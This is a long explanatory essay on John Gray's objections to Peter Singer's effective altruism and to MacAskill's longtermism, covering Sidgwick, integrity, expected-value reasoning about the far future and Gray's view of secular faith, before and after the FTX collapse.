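# John Gray on effective altruism and longtermism, before and after the FTX collapse

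## Gray, effective altruism and the texts in question

John Gray is a British political philosopher and one of the harsher critics of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. In May 2015, he attacked the Australian philosopher Peter Singer's version of that ideal in an essay for The New York Review of Books. In a 2023 podcast interview, Conversations with Tyler's *John Gray on Pessimism, Liberalism, and Theism*, he briefly dismissed the kind of reasoning about the remote future that supports longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is one of the main moral priorities of the present day. The movement suffered its worst scandal between the essay and the interview. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, went bankrupt in November 2022, and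 a New York court convicted him of fraud a year later. Most of Gray's criticism of effective altruism therefore predates the scandal, and his later remark does not mention it.

Gray went to Oxford from a grammar school in the north-east of England, and his early books dealt with John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek. He was for a time close to the Thatcherite New Right but was breaking with it by the early 1990s, according to Prospect's *John Gray's challenge to liberals* (2023). He attacked global capitalism in *False Dawn* (1998), a decade before the financial crash. In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), he distinguished liberals who look for rational agreement on the best way of life from those who would settle for terms of coexistence among people with conflicting values, and he sided with the second group. In *Straw Dogs* (2002), perhaps his most influential book, he describes humans as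 animals who cannot live without illusions. He retired from academic life in 2007 as Professor of European Thought at the London School of Economics, as the journalist Andrew Sullivan notes in *Transcript* (2023). Since then he has written for general readers, often in the New Statesman, a British political weekly.

Gray is an atheist with a low opinion of most atheism. In his Conversations with Tyler interview, he complained that atheists tend to keep the categories of the religion they reject. His standing example is the belief in progress, which he considers a secular version of divine providence. He accepts that things get better, and said he was grateful for his recent cataract surgery. But he argues that scientific knowledge accumulates while ethical and political gains are fragile, and that a general collapse can wipe out both. He also holds that "humanity" cannot do or choose anything,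 since there are only many human beings with conflicting purposes. He was probably disposed by temperament to dislike a movement that hopes to improve the whole species' prospects by calculation, but this is a guess and no substitute for his arguments.

### The basic concepts

Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one producing the most value, counted impartially. A utilitarian with one lifeboat who can reach either her brother or five drowning strangers would save the strangers. Utilitarians have disagreed about whether value lies in pleasure, happiness or the satisfaction of preferences. But as Gray observes in The New York Review of Books, they agree that more value is always better than less.

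Few real choices have certain results, so anyone who wants to maximise value needs a way to rank gambles. The usual way is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a 1 in 100 chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 lives, so it ranks above a project that is certain to save nine. By this rule, a very small probability can outweigh a certainty if the prize is large enough. This hardly matters to a donor comparing two malaria charities, but it becomes very important when the prize is the whole human future.

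Effective altruism applies this habit of comparison to charity. The journalist Sophie McBain (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion*, gives the example of a £6 gift, which makes almost no difference to an animal shelter but could protect a child from malaria. For harder comparisons, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, proposed using the quality-adjusted life year in *Doing Good Better* (2015). Health economists use this unit to put illnesses on one scale, where a year in perfect health counts as 1, a year with untreated AIDS as 0.5 and a year of blindness as 0.4. In MacAskill's example, $10,000 can pay either for an operation that saves a 20-year-old from blindness or for drugs that improve the life of a 30-year-old with AIDS and extend it by ten years. He chose the operation because the younger patient can expect another 50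 years, which gives a gain of 50 × 0.6 = 30 quality-adjusted years. He called the measure imperfect and contested but thought it mostly good enough. McBain objects that it values a blind person's life less than a sighted person's.

A person can accept much of this without being a utilitarian. She may want the tenth of her income that she gives away to do as much good as possible, and still deny that morality consists in maximising anything. Gray's essay is about Singer, who does not deny this, and it is an open question how much of the criticism applies to donors with more modest views.

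Earning to give means taking a highly paid job in order to donate much of the income. In McBain's version of the argument, a doctor in a poor country who performs ten life-saving operations a week saves about 500 people a year, while a banker who pays the salaries of ten such doctors saves ten times as many. The argument also relies heavily on the claim that if a student turns down medicine, somebody else will probably fill the post, whereas another banker would probably not give the money away. MacAskill presented Bankman-Fried with the case for earning to give in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Radical Philosophy's *The toxic ideology of longtermism*.

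Longtermism is a claim about whose interests count. In *Save the Children's Children*, a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher Julian Baggini identifies the three premises of MacAskill's case for it: future people matter, there may be very many of them, and present people can make their lives go better. A longtermist might therefore fund bed nets only after funding work to prevent an engineered pandemic that could kill everyone. Such a pandemic would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

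### From famine relief to the far future

The movement's origins go back to Singer's 1972 paper "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Its best-known argument starts with a toddler drowning in a shallow pond. It would be wrong to walk past to keep one's clothes clean, and the obvious explanation is that we ought to prevent something very bad when we can do so with little sacrifice. That principle doesn't depend on distance, so if it holds at the pond, it also holds for a child in a flood thousands of miles away whom a small donation could save. Singer concluded that failing to give is as wrong as walking past. He also saw no logical place to stop giving until a further gift would harm the giver and the giver's family as much as it helped the recipients.

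Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, took this more or less literally and pledged to give away everything he earned above £20,000. MacAskill, who had come to Oxford as a postgraduate, met Ord there and made a similar pledge. In 2009 the two launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise 10 per cent of their income to charity. That is a far lighter demand than the one in the 1972 paper, and presumably easier to spread. The 23 original members included Singer. McBain dates the other founding institutions to 2011, when MacAskill and Ben Todd set up 80,000 Hours to give graduates careers advice and promote earning to give, and 2012, when MacAskill and Ord founded the Centre for Effective Altruism to build the movement through university groups and conferences. By 2021, Todd estimated, donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement worldwide, much of it from the Facebook co-founder Dustin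 Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Effective altruism first focused on poverty and disease. A reviewer for City Journal traces its later interest in the far future to the pond argument, since if distance in space makes no moral difference, it is hard to see why distance in time should. Ord's book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, came out in 2020, and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* followed in 2022. Funding also shifted towards longtermism. In October 2022, weeks before the bankruptcy, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) described millions going into new ventures such as Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund and the Longtermism Fund of Longview Philanthropy. An analysis by the Economist, which McBain cites, put the longtermist share of the movement's funding at 40 per cent by 2022. Most of the funding therefore still went to other causes, which critics overlook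 when they treat effective altruism and longtermism as one thing.

Expected-value calculations drew funds toward the long-term future. McBain reports MacAskill's calculation that $100 spent on pandemic preparedness could add 200 million future lives, while the same $100 given to an anti-malaria charity would save 0.025 of a life. The malaria figure is an average, equivalent to one life for every $4,000, and people can check it against what bed nets cost and what they achieve. The pandemic figure depends on estimates of how many people the future could hold and how far $100 lowers the odds of extinction. Nobody can check those estimates in the same way, and Gray's complaint in 2023 concerns this sort of speculation.

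### What Gray wrote, and when

Gray's fullest treatment of the subject is his May 2015 essay in The New York Review of Books. In it he reviews Singer's book *The Most Good You Can Do* and mainly argues that Singer never shows why a rational person should aim to do the most good. Gray discusses kidney donors, anxious shoppers and a millionaire who gave away nearly all his fortune. He does not discuss future generations, so later readers have to infer any implications for longtermism. FTX did not yet exist when the essay was published.

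The economist Tyler Cowen recorded the interview on 24 October 2023, while Bankman-Fried was on trial, and Conversations with Tyler released it on 29 November, after the verdict. Cowen asked which cause Gray would support with a billion dollars. Gray chose animal conservation and, explaining how he would go about it, said he would not decide on the "highly speculative grounds" of effective altruists and others who extrapolate over millions of years. He did not name MacAskill or Bankman-Fried, or use the word longtermism. He made the remark in passing during a long, wide-ranging conversation, and it is too slight to treat as a worked-out position.

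A larger group of texts, mostly in the New Statesman, concerns artificial intelligence and the religious hopes that Gray finds in science. *The human era is ending* (2023), published on 12 August, reviews James Barrat's book on the dangers of AI. In it Gray calls the idea that evolution tends towards a single godlike intelligence "a relic of monotheism". *The new age of magical thinking* (2024), published on 10 January, reviews a history of Renaissance magicians. Gray describes scientism, the faith that science can deliver people from hunger, ageing and death, as an ersatz religion. A week later the magazine printed *John Gray and Peter Thiel* (2024), Gray's conversation with the venture capitalist in Oxford the previous October. Gray suggests there that giving up faith in science would leave some people with nihilism or despair. In the most recent text, *AI will dissolve civilisation as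 we know it* (2026), from the issue of 22 April, he says that those who look to AI for salvation are searching for the absent God of monotheism.

These pieces are relevant to longtermism because longtermists worry a lot about AI, and because Gray's account of secular faith seems to fit some of what they say, though he does not apply it to them. He also does not treat every fear of catastrophe as disguised religion, though a reader who knew only his phrase about monotheism would expect him to be more dismissive. In the 2023 review, Gray grants that it is tempting to read the dispute over AI as a clash of apocalyptic myths, but he declines to read Barrat that way because he thinks Barrat argues from evidence. In 2026, Gray credits Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, with grasping the technology's existential risks.

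Prospect's review of *The New Leviathans*, which Gray published in September 2023, covers the book's treatment of liberalism, China and AI but does not mention MacAskill or FTX. This is only weak evidence that the book does not discuss them. Gray's New Statesman author page and UnHerd's list of his pieces for that site from 2018 to October 2023 include no article on *What We Owe the Future* or FTX. However, the author page shows only a handful of his essays, so such an article may well exist.

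The New Statesman published attacks on effective altruism and longtermism in those years that are easy to misattribute to Gray, its best-known philosopher. Paris Marx criticised MacAskill's book in *Elon Musk's useful philosopher*, published on 14 November 2022. A month later, Will Dunn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried exposes the moral conceit of effective altruism*, wrote that Bankman-Fried and his like believed in a religion that finds the living world irrelevant and preaches an unknowable future. This passage is the most likely to be mistaken for Gray's because it connects his theme of secular faith to the FTX affair. McBain wrote the long report on the movement after Bankman-Fried's fall, which the magazine first ran on 20 September 2023 and updated on 3 November after the conviction.

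## Why Gray rejects the ideal of doing the most good

Gray (2015), in *How and how not to be good*, asks why anyone should give up a moral conviction to do the most good. Most people, he writes in The New York Review of Books, don't think of ethics that way. They try to meet their obligations to those who depend on them, to cultivate virtues, and never to do certain things whatever the results. When their values conflict, they weigh them against each other and sometimes find no single right answer. Peter Singer has to regard nearly everyone who has ever lived as irrational in this respect, and Gray doesn't think Singer has justified that conclusion.

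### Comte and the museum wing

Gray sees a precedent for Singer in Auguste Comte (1798–1857), the French philosopher who coined the word "altruism". Comte held that only science gives genuine knowledge and that ethics should become a branch of it. On this positivist view, observation and measurement will solve a moral dilemma as they would a problem in chemistry, and people who go on disagreeing must be ignorant or irrational. Comte also founded a church with daily rituals, such as touching the parts of the skull that phrenologists connected with altruistic impulses. Gray predicts that Singer's movement will fade away as Comte's church did.

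Comte and Singer disagree about the role of feeling in altruism. Comte thought reasoning alone would never make people altruistic, which is why he prescribed rituals. Singer thinks strong empathy can get in the way. He cites a study in which people who saw a photograph of one sick child gave more than people who saw photographs of eight, though the same sum would have saved all eight. According to Gray, Singer shares Comte's belief that moral questions have objective answers, which anyone with the facts and enough reasoning power could find. Gray's example is a donor choosing whether to put $100,000 towards a new museum wing or towards curing blindness in poor countries.

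The wing costs $50 million, so the donor's $100,000 pays for 1/500 of it. If a million people visit the wing each year over a useful life of 50 years, it will improve 50 million visits, and the donor can take credit for 1/500 of them, or 100,000. A cure costs $100, so the same money would spare 1,000 people from blindness. The donor would give up 100 better museum visits for each person who keeps her sight. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Good Philanthropy, Bad Philanthropy, and Their Role in International Development*, Singer said that $100 was higher than most published estimates and that he had picked it to make the maths easy.

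Gray disputes the step from the two totals to a verdict, not the arithmetic. He says Singer treats that step as incontrovertible. But Singer had argued for it two years earlier, in a New York Times article that a blogger quotes in *Good Charity, Bad Charity* (2013). Singer imagined a demon who blinds one in every 100 visitors to the new wing for 15 years. He wrote that you would have to be nuts to go in, and that the visit still wouldn't be worth the risk if the demon blinded only one in 1,000. So preventing one case of blindness is worth more than 1,000 visits, but it costs the donor only as much as 100. This is presumably how he concluded that the blindness charity offers "at least 10 times the value" of the museum. Createquity's *Uncomfortable Thoughts* (2013) reports that this line upset the arts world.

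The blogger refused to base decisions about real donations on a thought experiment about a demon. Gray doesn't mention the demon, but his view of moral reasoning suggests a similar answer. The story shows that a visitor wouldn't risk her eyes for an afternoon looking at pictures, but it doesn't follow that a donor has to rank every cause by the same method, or that she does wrong if she gives to a museum she loves.

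Still, the museum example is weak support for Gray's argument. Someone can believe that beauty and health are different kinds of good, with no common unit, and still be sure that the sight of 1,000 people matters more than 100,000 slightly better visits. The calculation also doesn't lead to the world Gray fears, in which relieving suffering has overriding priority over aesthetic pleasure. The wing costs a dollar per visit. If a case of blindness were exactly as bad as losing 1,000 visits, the museum would become the better buy once preventing a case cost more than $1,000. In *The logic of effective altruism*, Singer did not even say that New York's big museums should have spent their building funds on eye care, since they exist for another purpose and past donors might have sued.

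The comparison with Comte also fails on the source of moral knowledge. Singer needs observation to learn what an eye operation costs, but he thinks we know directly through reason that we should aim at the general good, much as we know a truth of mathematics. He takes this view, which is very unlike Comte's, from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick.

### Sidgwick's unsolved problem

Sidgwick (1838–1900), whom Gray considers the greatest of the utilitarians, found two principles self-evident. Rational egoism requires each person to pursue her own good, while rational benevolence requires her to aim at the good of all, counting her own as no more important than anybody else's. Suppose a woman could save several strangers by giving away the money she needs for a comfortable old age. Benevolence requires her to give it away and egoism requires her to keep it, and Sidgwick could find no further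 principle to settle the matter. He called this the dualism of practical reason, and admitted at the end of *The Methods of Ethics* that it left a fundamental contradiction in our intuitions about reasonable conduct.

Sidgwick thought he could reconcile the two principles only if the world had a moral order that rewarded benevolence in the long run, so that both recommended the same acts. But he had resigned his Cambridge fellowship because he no longer accepted the doctrines of the Church of England, so he couldn't simply assume such an order. Instead, he spent decades on psychical research, hoping for evidence that the mind survives death. Gray calls it "question-begging and disingenuous" of Singer to quote the principle of benevolence and leave out its rival. He adds that Sidgwick's phrase "the point of view of the Universe" is a remnant of theism, because the universe has no point of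 view without a presiding deity.

The remark about the deity is neat but doesn't prove much. Sidgwick qualified the phrase with "if I may say so", and people can judge impartially without imagining a cosmic spectator. The omission is more serious, because a reader who knew Sidgwick only from the passages Gray quotes would think Sidgwick had shown that reason requires benevolence.

Gray also doesn't mention that Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, a philosopher at the University of Łódź, had already claimed to resolve the dualism in favour of impartiality. They published the argument in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012), three years before his essay, and developed it in their 2014 book on Sidgwick, *The Point of View of the Universe*. Gray cites that book in a footnote, where he criticises it for neglecting the psychical research.

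De Lazari-Radek and Singer base their argument on how people come to hold the two principles. An intuition is less trustworthy if a process unrelated to truth would have produced it anyway. Natural selection would have led people to favour themselves and their kin whether or not they had good reason to, because those who did so left more descendants. It would not have led them to care equally about strangers, because people who do so usually leave fewer descendants. The belief in universal benevolence therefore probably has another source, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer propose is reason. Humans evolved the capacity to reason because it helped them survive, but it also let them discover truths that don't help anyone survive, in advanced physics and in ethics.

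Bart Schultz, whose biography of Sidgwick Gray recommends in a footnote, called this argument ingenious but "somewhat hostage to the fortunes of evolutionary psychology" in his review of *The Point of View of the Universe*. De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede that their argument is in trouble if the capacity for moral reasoning did not come with our other reasoning abilities.

In *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp (2016) raised a different problem, which is that evolution should favour concern for relatives, and this is neither egoism nor universal benevolence. Both views may be extensions of evolved concerns, egoism of people's concern for themselves and benevolence of their concern for others. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, replied that looking after oneself normally raises one's fitness, while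 helping strangers normally lowers it. They called their case "persuasive but not decisive", which seems about right.

Crisp (2025) has since moved towards their view. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which reuses their title, he imagines two distant planets. On one, rational beings throw away value for no reason. On the other, they sacrifice their own good for others and attach no importance to who benefits. He finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the wasteful beings than of the unselfish ones. But the principle he now calls incontrovertible is only that people have some reason, all else equal, to choose the outcome with more total happiness. Rights, desert or love for one's family could still outweigh that reason.

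That qualification matters because Gray isn't defending egoism. A father who keeps a promise to his son when he could do more good elsewhere is not being selfish. Crisp argued in 2016 that utilitarians have not defeated W. D. Ross's theory, in which keeping promises, gratitude, justice and doing good all carry weight and people have to judge between them case by case. Ross's theory is close to Gray's picture of ordinary ethics, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer could refute egoism and still need a separate argument against Gray. Their evolutionary account gives them part of that argument, since natural selection would make parents favour their own children, but it is much less clear how the account would explain away a refusal to work in a death camp.

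### Integrity and the Auschwitz guard

Singer asks whether a guard at Auschwitz could justify staying in his post if he believed, correctly, that a more brutal man would replace him. The case for staying depends on the same argument about replacement that supports earning to give. It also depends on negative responsibility, the doctrine that people are responsible for the evils they could have prevented, which would make a guard who resigned responsible for his replacement's extra cruelty. Singer concludes that strict utilitarians would have to accept that at least some of the guards were not acting wrongly. Gray answers that people who would refuse the job have made no mistake in reasoning. They believe the work is wrong in itself, and giving up that belief for a theory would compromise their integrity.

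Gray takes this language from the British philosopher Bernard Williams, whose integrity objection says that utilitarianism alienates people from the commitments that give their lives meaning. A utilitarian must be ready to drop any project or attachment whenever doing so would produce more good overall. Singer replies that effective altruists live more in accordance with their values than most people do, because doing the most good is their core conviction. He also says that they can detach themselves from personal considerations, which Williams thought impossible. Gray sees this detachment as the alienation Williams described. Effective altruists may feel fulfilled, he says, but they are bound to see their lives as means to the greatest good.

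Gray's best evidence is Julia Wise, whom Singer admires. She used to ask herself in shops whether she needed ice cream as much as a poor woman needed a vaccination for her child, until she and her husband fixed a sum to give away and budgeted with the rest. She badly wanted children but thought it would be immoral to have them. She changed her mind because she decided she would be "of more use to the world" as a parent than as "a broken-down altruist". This is just the kind of reason Gray has in mind, since it justifies even having children by the total good it does.

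Gray goes too far when he says that many will see such lives as "deformed by a simple-minded and disputable theory". *Moral Renegades* (Simpson, 2016) reviews a book by the journalist Larissa MacFarquhar that portrays Wise and other extreme altruists at length. Some of them wreck relationships or come close to breakdown, but Simpson finds their lives as rich and complex as any, full of love and danger as well as despair. Wise did find a way to buy ice cream, and a few pages of anecdotes in a review can't settle whether these people are alienated.

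Jeff McMahan, an Oxford moral philosopher, gives the fullest published answer to Gray in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*. He accuses Gray and several other critics of borrowing Williams's objections without defending them. McMahan argues that if my own life and projects can excuse me from saving a stranger, they should equally excuse me for killing her, provided killing her mattered as much to my projects. Nobody accepts that conclusion, so he thinks the excuse must be weaker than it looks.

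This argument works against someone who uses integrity to get out of a duty, but not against the guard who resigns, because he thinks morality forbids the job and isn't asking to do less than it requires. A commenter under McMahan's article on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly objected that McMahan treats a disagreement about what morality is as a complaint that it is too demanding. Gray's defence of parents who put their own children first is more vulnerable to the argument. He needs to explain why love for a child can justify leaving a stranger to die but can't justify killing one, and appealing to integrity doesn't explain this.

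McMahan makes a stronger objection when he counts Gray's uses of "in the view of most people", "for most of us" and similar phrases. He agrees that most people don't equate ethics with doing the most good, but says this is largely irrelevant to whether they should. He adds that slave drivers also acted in line with most people's views. Gray can reply that he cites common opinion only to show who has the burden of proof. But he relies on it heavily, which is odd for someone who wrote *Straw Dogs*.

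Gray also anticipates a reply from indirect utilitarians, who use the calculation in theory but let people live by ordinary motives and rules. They argue that a mother who stopped to calculate the general good before comforting her child would probably do less good than one who simply loved him. Gray thinks this concedes too little, because under their theory her special love is still a useful weakness, and a purely rational being would care only about the good of the whole.

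This is accurate as a criticism of Singer. Singer and de Lazari-Radek believe that all reasons for action are impartial. They would not blame a rich woman for giving away only a tenth of her income, because blame might discourage her and praise might encourage others, but they still think she acts wrongly if she could do more good by giving more. They also think that someone who picks the sorbet she likes less acts slightly wrongly, because she brings less pleasure into the world. They admit that many people will find this absurd. Gray describes Singer as a preference utilitarian, but Singer (2025) explains in *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)* that, while working on the 2014 book, he came to think that pleasure is what matters.

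### Singer's ideal and the movement's

McMahan says that critics like Gray attack utilitarianism and think they have refuted effective altruism. Singer's pond argument needs only one common intuition and a demand for consistency, and the philosopher Peter Unger later reached a similar conclusion while disclaiming any moral theory. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) makes the same complaint and names Gray, who he says refers to "utilitarian effective altruists". In the 2015 essay, Gray uses that phrase only when quoting Singer, and at one point he writes of effective altruism "as Singer understands it". MacAskill's evidence is therefore poor, but the complaint is fair, because Gray soon drops the qualification and writes as if all effective altruists thought like Singer.

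MacAskill defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, and then using the results to try to improve the world. Effective altruists provisionally take the good to be wellbeing, and they count everyone's equally. The definition doesn't specify how much anyone should give, so a woman who sets aside £3,000 a year and looks for the best use of it qualifies, whatever she does with the rest of her income. MacAskill adds that the movement has a strong norm against letting ends justify means, and that its members need not think wellbeing is the only thing of value.

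If that is effective altruism, much of Gray's essay applies only to Singer and those who share his ethics. The woman with £3,000 doesn't have to resolve Sidgwick's dualism, because she needs only a reason to do good, not a proof that reason demands it above everything else. She can refuse to be a camp guard on any terms, and she can love her children more than strangers without considering that a moral lapse. MacAskill leaves open whether someone who has decided to do good must still choose the best option when it would violate her integrity. He also says that experimental evidence is generally irrelevant to ethics, so the charge of positivism doesn't apply to him either.

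MacAskill's definition doesn't establish what members believe. He calls it an exercise in engineering, and he designed it partly to suit people with many different moral views. He also reports a 2017 survey of 1,843 members in which 52.8 per cent leaned towards utilitarianism and another 12.6 per cent towards some other theory that judges acts by their consequences. Only 3.9 per cent chose deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results. Asked whether they saw effective altruism more as an obligation or an opportunity, 56.5 per cent chose duty or obligation. The respondents volunteered, and some may not have understood the terms, but Gray was not attacking a fringe view. Singer has written that a fully ethical life involves doing the most good we can, though he also endorsed the looser definition that MacAskill drew up for the Centre for Effective Altruism.

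Gray's doubts about comparing different kinds of good apply to effective altruism even as MacAskill describes it. MacAskill leaves the intrinsic value of art and biodiversity out of the calculation, and he thinks it unlikely that effective altruists will work on either for its own sake in the foreseeable future. He defends this as a working assumption, arguing that with so much suffering that money can relieve, the best ways of promoting wellbeing are broadly the best ways of promoting the good. That is plausible when the alternative is funding another museum wing. But a donor who values an ancient forest for its own sake would have to compare its value with human welfare to know whether the assumption holds, and MacAskill gives her no way to make that comparison.

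## Why Gray distrusts reasoning about the far future

MacAskill's definition of effective altruism leaves open how far ahead a donor should look. In *What We Owe the Future*, he argues for longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. He bases this on the three premises that Baggini picked out: future people count, there could be a great many of them, and we can make their lives better.

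He supports the first premise with the example of a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a trail. If a child will later cut herself on the pieces, the hiker has a reason to pick them up, whether she comes along next week or in a century. For the second, he supposes that humanity lasts a million years, like a typical mammal species, and that its population stays at the current level. In that case, 80 trillion people are still to come, or 10,000 for every person alive now. The third premise needs evidence from history, and his longest example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists.

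As the Oxford wellbeing researcher Michael Plant pointed out in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* (2023), it doesn't follow that helping future people is a key moral priority. Philosophers also matter, there could be many of them, and we could make their lives go better, but nobody would infer the same about helping them. The argument needs a further premise, that money or effort put into the far future does more good than the same amount put into something else. Longtermists usually support that premise with expected value reasoning.

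### An example with 80 trillion people

Suppose a programme to prevent engineered pandemics costs $1 billion and cuts the risk of human extinction by one in a million. With 80 trillion lives at stake, it would save an expected 80 million lives (80 trillion × 0.000001). That is 320 times the 250,000 people an anti-malaria charity could save with the same money, at $4,000 a life.

If the true reduction in risk is a thousand times smaller, the programme is worth 80,000 expected lives, and the malaria charity saves about three times as many. There is no record of past human extinctions that could help anyone tell one in a million from one in a billion. The figure of 80 trillion is also uncertain, because it assumes that humanity survives every later danger. If the risk of extinction were 1 per cent in each century, humanity could expect to last only about another hundred centuries, in which 800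 billion people would live. The original one-in-a-million programme would then be worth 800,000 expected lives, only about three times as many as the malaria charity would save.

Not knowing whether the programme helps at all is a worse problem. Research on dangerous viruses might prevent a pandemic or start one. If it is equally likely to raise or lower the risk of extinction by one in a million, its expected value is zero. If the odds are 60 to 40 that it lowers the risk, the expected gain is 16 million lives, and if those odds are reversed, the expected loss is just as large. The calculation therefore can't guide someone who doesn't know whether the research is more likely to help or to harm, however many future people she includes.

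The value of preventing extinction could also be negative, because the future might be bad. MacAskill thinks a very good future is much likelier than a very bad one, since people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu accept this claim about motives but reply that people can do harm without malice. A driver could kill a crowd on any day, but she can't choose to save as many. Accidents and side effects are therefore more likely to make things worse than better, and if they made most future lives worse than no life at all, preventing extinction would be a loss.

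The comparison with malaria also treats existing and hypothetical people alike. The child under the bed net already exists, while most of the 80 trillion are hypothetical, as Plant says, because whether they ever live depends on what people do now. Many philosophers doubt that failing to create someone wrongs or harms her. MacAskill's answer is close to the total view, which holds that an outcome is as good as the sum of wellbeing in it, so adding a happy life improves the world. Plant objects that MacAskill calls his premises simple when they depend on a theory that philosophers dispute fiercely.

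### Gray's shorter horizon

In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Gray called extrapolation over millions of years a "very unsound" way to reason morally because too much in it is "speculative and uncertain". He would make decisions for the next 50 or 100 years, or even less. He said he would probably spend Cowen's hypothetical billion on gorillas and tigers, because wars, poachers or disease could wipe them out, while most ants will probably survive whatever happens.

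Gray's objection is weak if it only appeals to uncertainty, because expected value is a method for choosing under uncertainty. It is stronger against calculations that rely on probabilities nobody can estimate to within a factor of a thousand. MacAskill partly agrees. He admits that a person in 1500 who wanted to improve life today would have had little idea what to do, and he compares longtermists to explorers who pack whatever seems useful for unknown country.

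In the early or mid-1980s, Gray met some Californians who planned to have their bodies or brains frozen until technology could revive them, perhaps in 50 or 100 years. He asked why they assumed that in 2085 there would still be American capitalism, enforceable contracts and a firm looking after their brains. The century before 1985 had included two world wars, the 1929 crash and, in Russia, the fall of an empire and a civil war. They were aghast and called his view appallingly pessimistic. He replied, in effect, that he only expected history to go on as before.

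The story counts against any longtermist plan that relies on an institution keeping its purpose for centuries, such as a charitable fund for people in the year 2500. It is a much weaker objection to preventing extinction. If a laboratory's safety rules stop an engineered plague this year, later people can exist without anyone honouring a contract in 2085. Gray's own hopes for conservation have the same time horizon he found so naive in the Californians, since tigers will need wardens and enforceable laws for most of a century. He could fairly answer that a reserve does some good every year it lasts, whereas freezing a brain achieves nothing unless the firm survives to the end.

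Gray's denial that humanity can do or choose anything also counts against MacAskill's comparison of humanity to an imprudent teenager with most of life ahead. A teenager can decide to drive more carefully, but 8 billion people have no common mind to make decisions. MacAskill's argument doesn't depend on the metaphor, though, because a government can fund vaccines and a company can refuse to release a dangerous model without everyone's consent. Gray's point is a stronger objection to schemes that need nearly every government to cooperate.

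Persson and Savulescu are just as pessimistic about cooperation, since people favour themselves and those close to them. They propose moral enhancement, including by biological means, to weaken that partiality. In January 2024, Gray had asked who decides what the faults are when transhumanists want to re-engineer human beings. He suggested that Stalin might have counted compassion for battlefield casualties as a fault.

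### Two worlds

Gray and MacAskill want different futures, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't settle their dispute. Gray described two worlds to Cowen. In one, 100 billion people live lives that are mostly very worth living, but there are no other species. In the other, far fewer people live well in the middle of a thriving biosphere. Gray prefers the second, and cites John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1848 that a world without its "flowery waste" would hardly be worth living in.

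Gray stipulates that the crowded world's inhabitants do well, which makes his example harder for someone who adds up wellbeing than the familiar puzzle in which a vast population with lives barely worth living outweighs a small happy one. According to Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, MacAskill holds that a civilisation that lasts twice as long or is twice as large is twice as good. MacAskill finds it most plausible that only wellbeing matters morally, and his overall assessment of animals' lives is fairly pessimistic. Together, these views seem to favour the crowded world, and the loss of the tigers might even increase total wellbeing.

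Gray offers no proof for this preference, and he says that many of his value judgements are aesthetic. But plenty of people would share it, and it doesn't require indifference to the far future. Extinction is permanent, so a donor who saves the tiger may do something that matters for a million years without forecasting what will happen in that time. MacAskill similarly writes that we can change our minds about something we have preserved but can never get back what we have destroyed.

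### Providence, rapture and Mars

Gray's other criticism concerns the origins of modern hopes for the future. The subtitle of his book *Black Mass* is *Apocalyptic Religion and the Death of Utopia*, and the theme runs through most of his later work. According to The Independent's review of another of his books, *The Immortalization Commission*, reading Norman Cohn's *The Pursuit of the Millennium* changed Gray's life. Cohn had found a pattern shared by medieval movements that awaited the millennium and twentieth-century totalitarian movements.

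In a New Humanist interview, *John Gray* (2018), Gray traces secular humanists' belief in progress to post-millennialism, a Christian doctrine on which Jesus would return but human beings would do most of the work of improving the world. Secular humanists, he says, kept the story and replaced Jesus with humanity. He told Cowen that they also kept the idea of providence, since they see history as a move from ignorance to knowledge with growing benefits. A believer can explain history's direction by God's purposes, but an atheist who expects the same direction needs another reason, and Gray sees none in the rise and fall of civilisations.

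Gray also sees eschatology in secular beliefs that keep the religious expectation that history will end in catastrophe or salvation. His usual example is the singularity, the supposed moment when technology overtakes humanity in an explosion of knowledge, which he likens to the rapture of Christian fundamentalists. In an April 2025 essay, *The realism of religion*, he called Elon Musk's plan to colonise Mars "eschatological" because Musk says its aim is to avert human extinction.

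That is the closest he comes to longtermism. Marx reports that Musk has called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy", but Gray mentions neither the book nor the movement in that essay. In his known texts he never calls longtermism a religion, so attributing that charge to him extends his argument. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, described longtermism as "akin to a secular religion" built around the worship of future value in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, published in Current Affairs in 2021.

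The extension works badly for providence, because MacAskill stresses that moral progress could have failed. He writes that slavery had nearly disappeared from France and England by the end of the twelfth century, yet both countries later traded slaves on a massive scale. He adds that totalitarian regimes grew out of democracies, and that the future could bring a permanent world dictatorship. Most of that passage is consistent with Gray's own views. Hyde makes the opposite complaint, that longtermists simply assume history isn't determined.

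Eschatology fits somewhat better. MacAskill suggests that civilisation can be shaped now but may soon become fixed, perhaps because of AI, which would make the present generation's choices decisive for everyone who follows. Plant asks whether people always think their own time is special, and notes that MacAskill has argued elsewhere against the idea that we live at the hinge of history.

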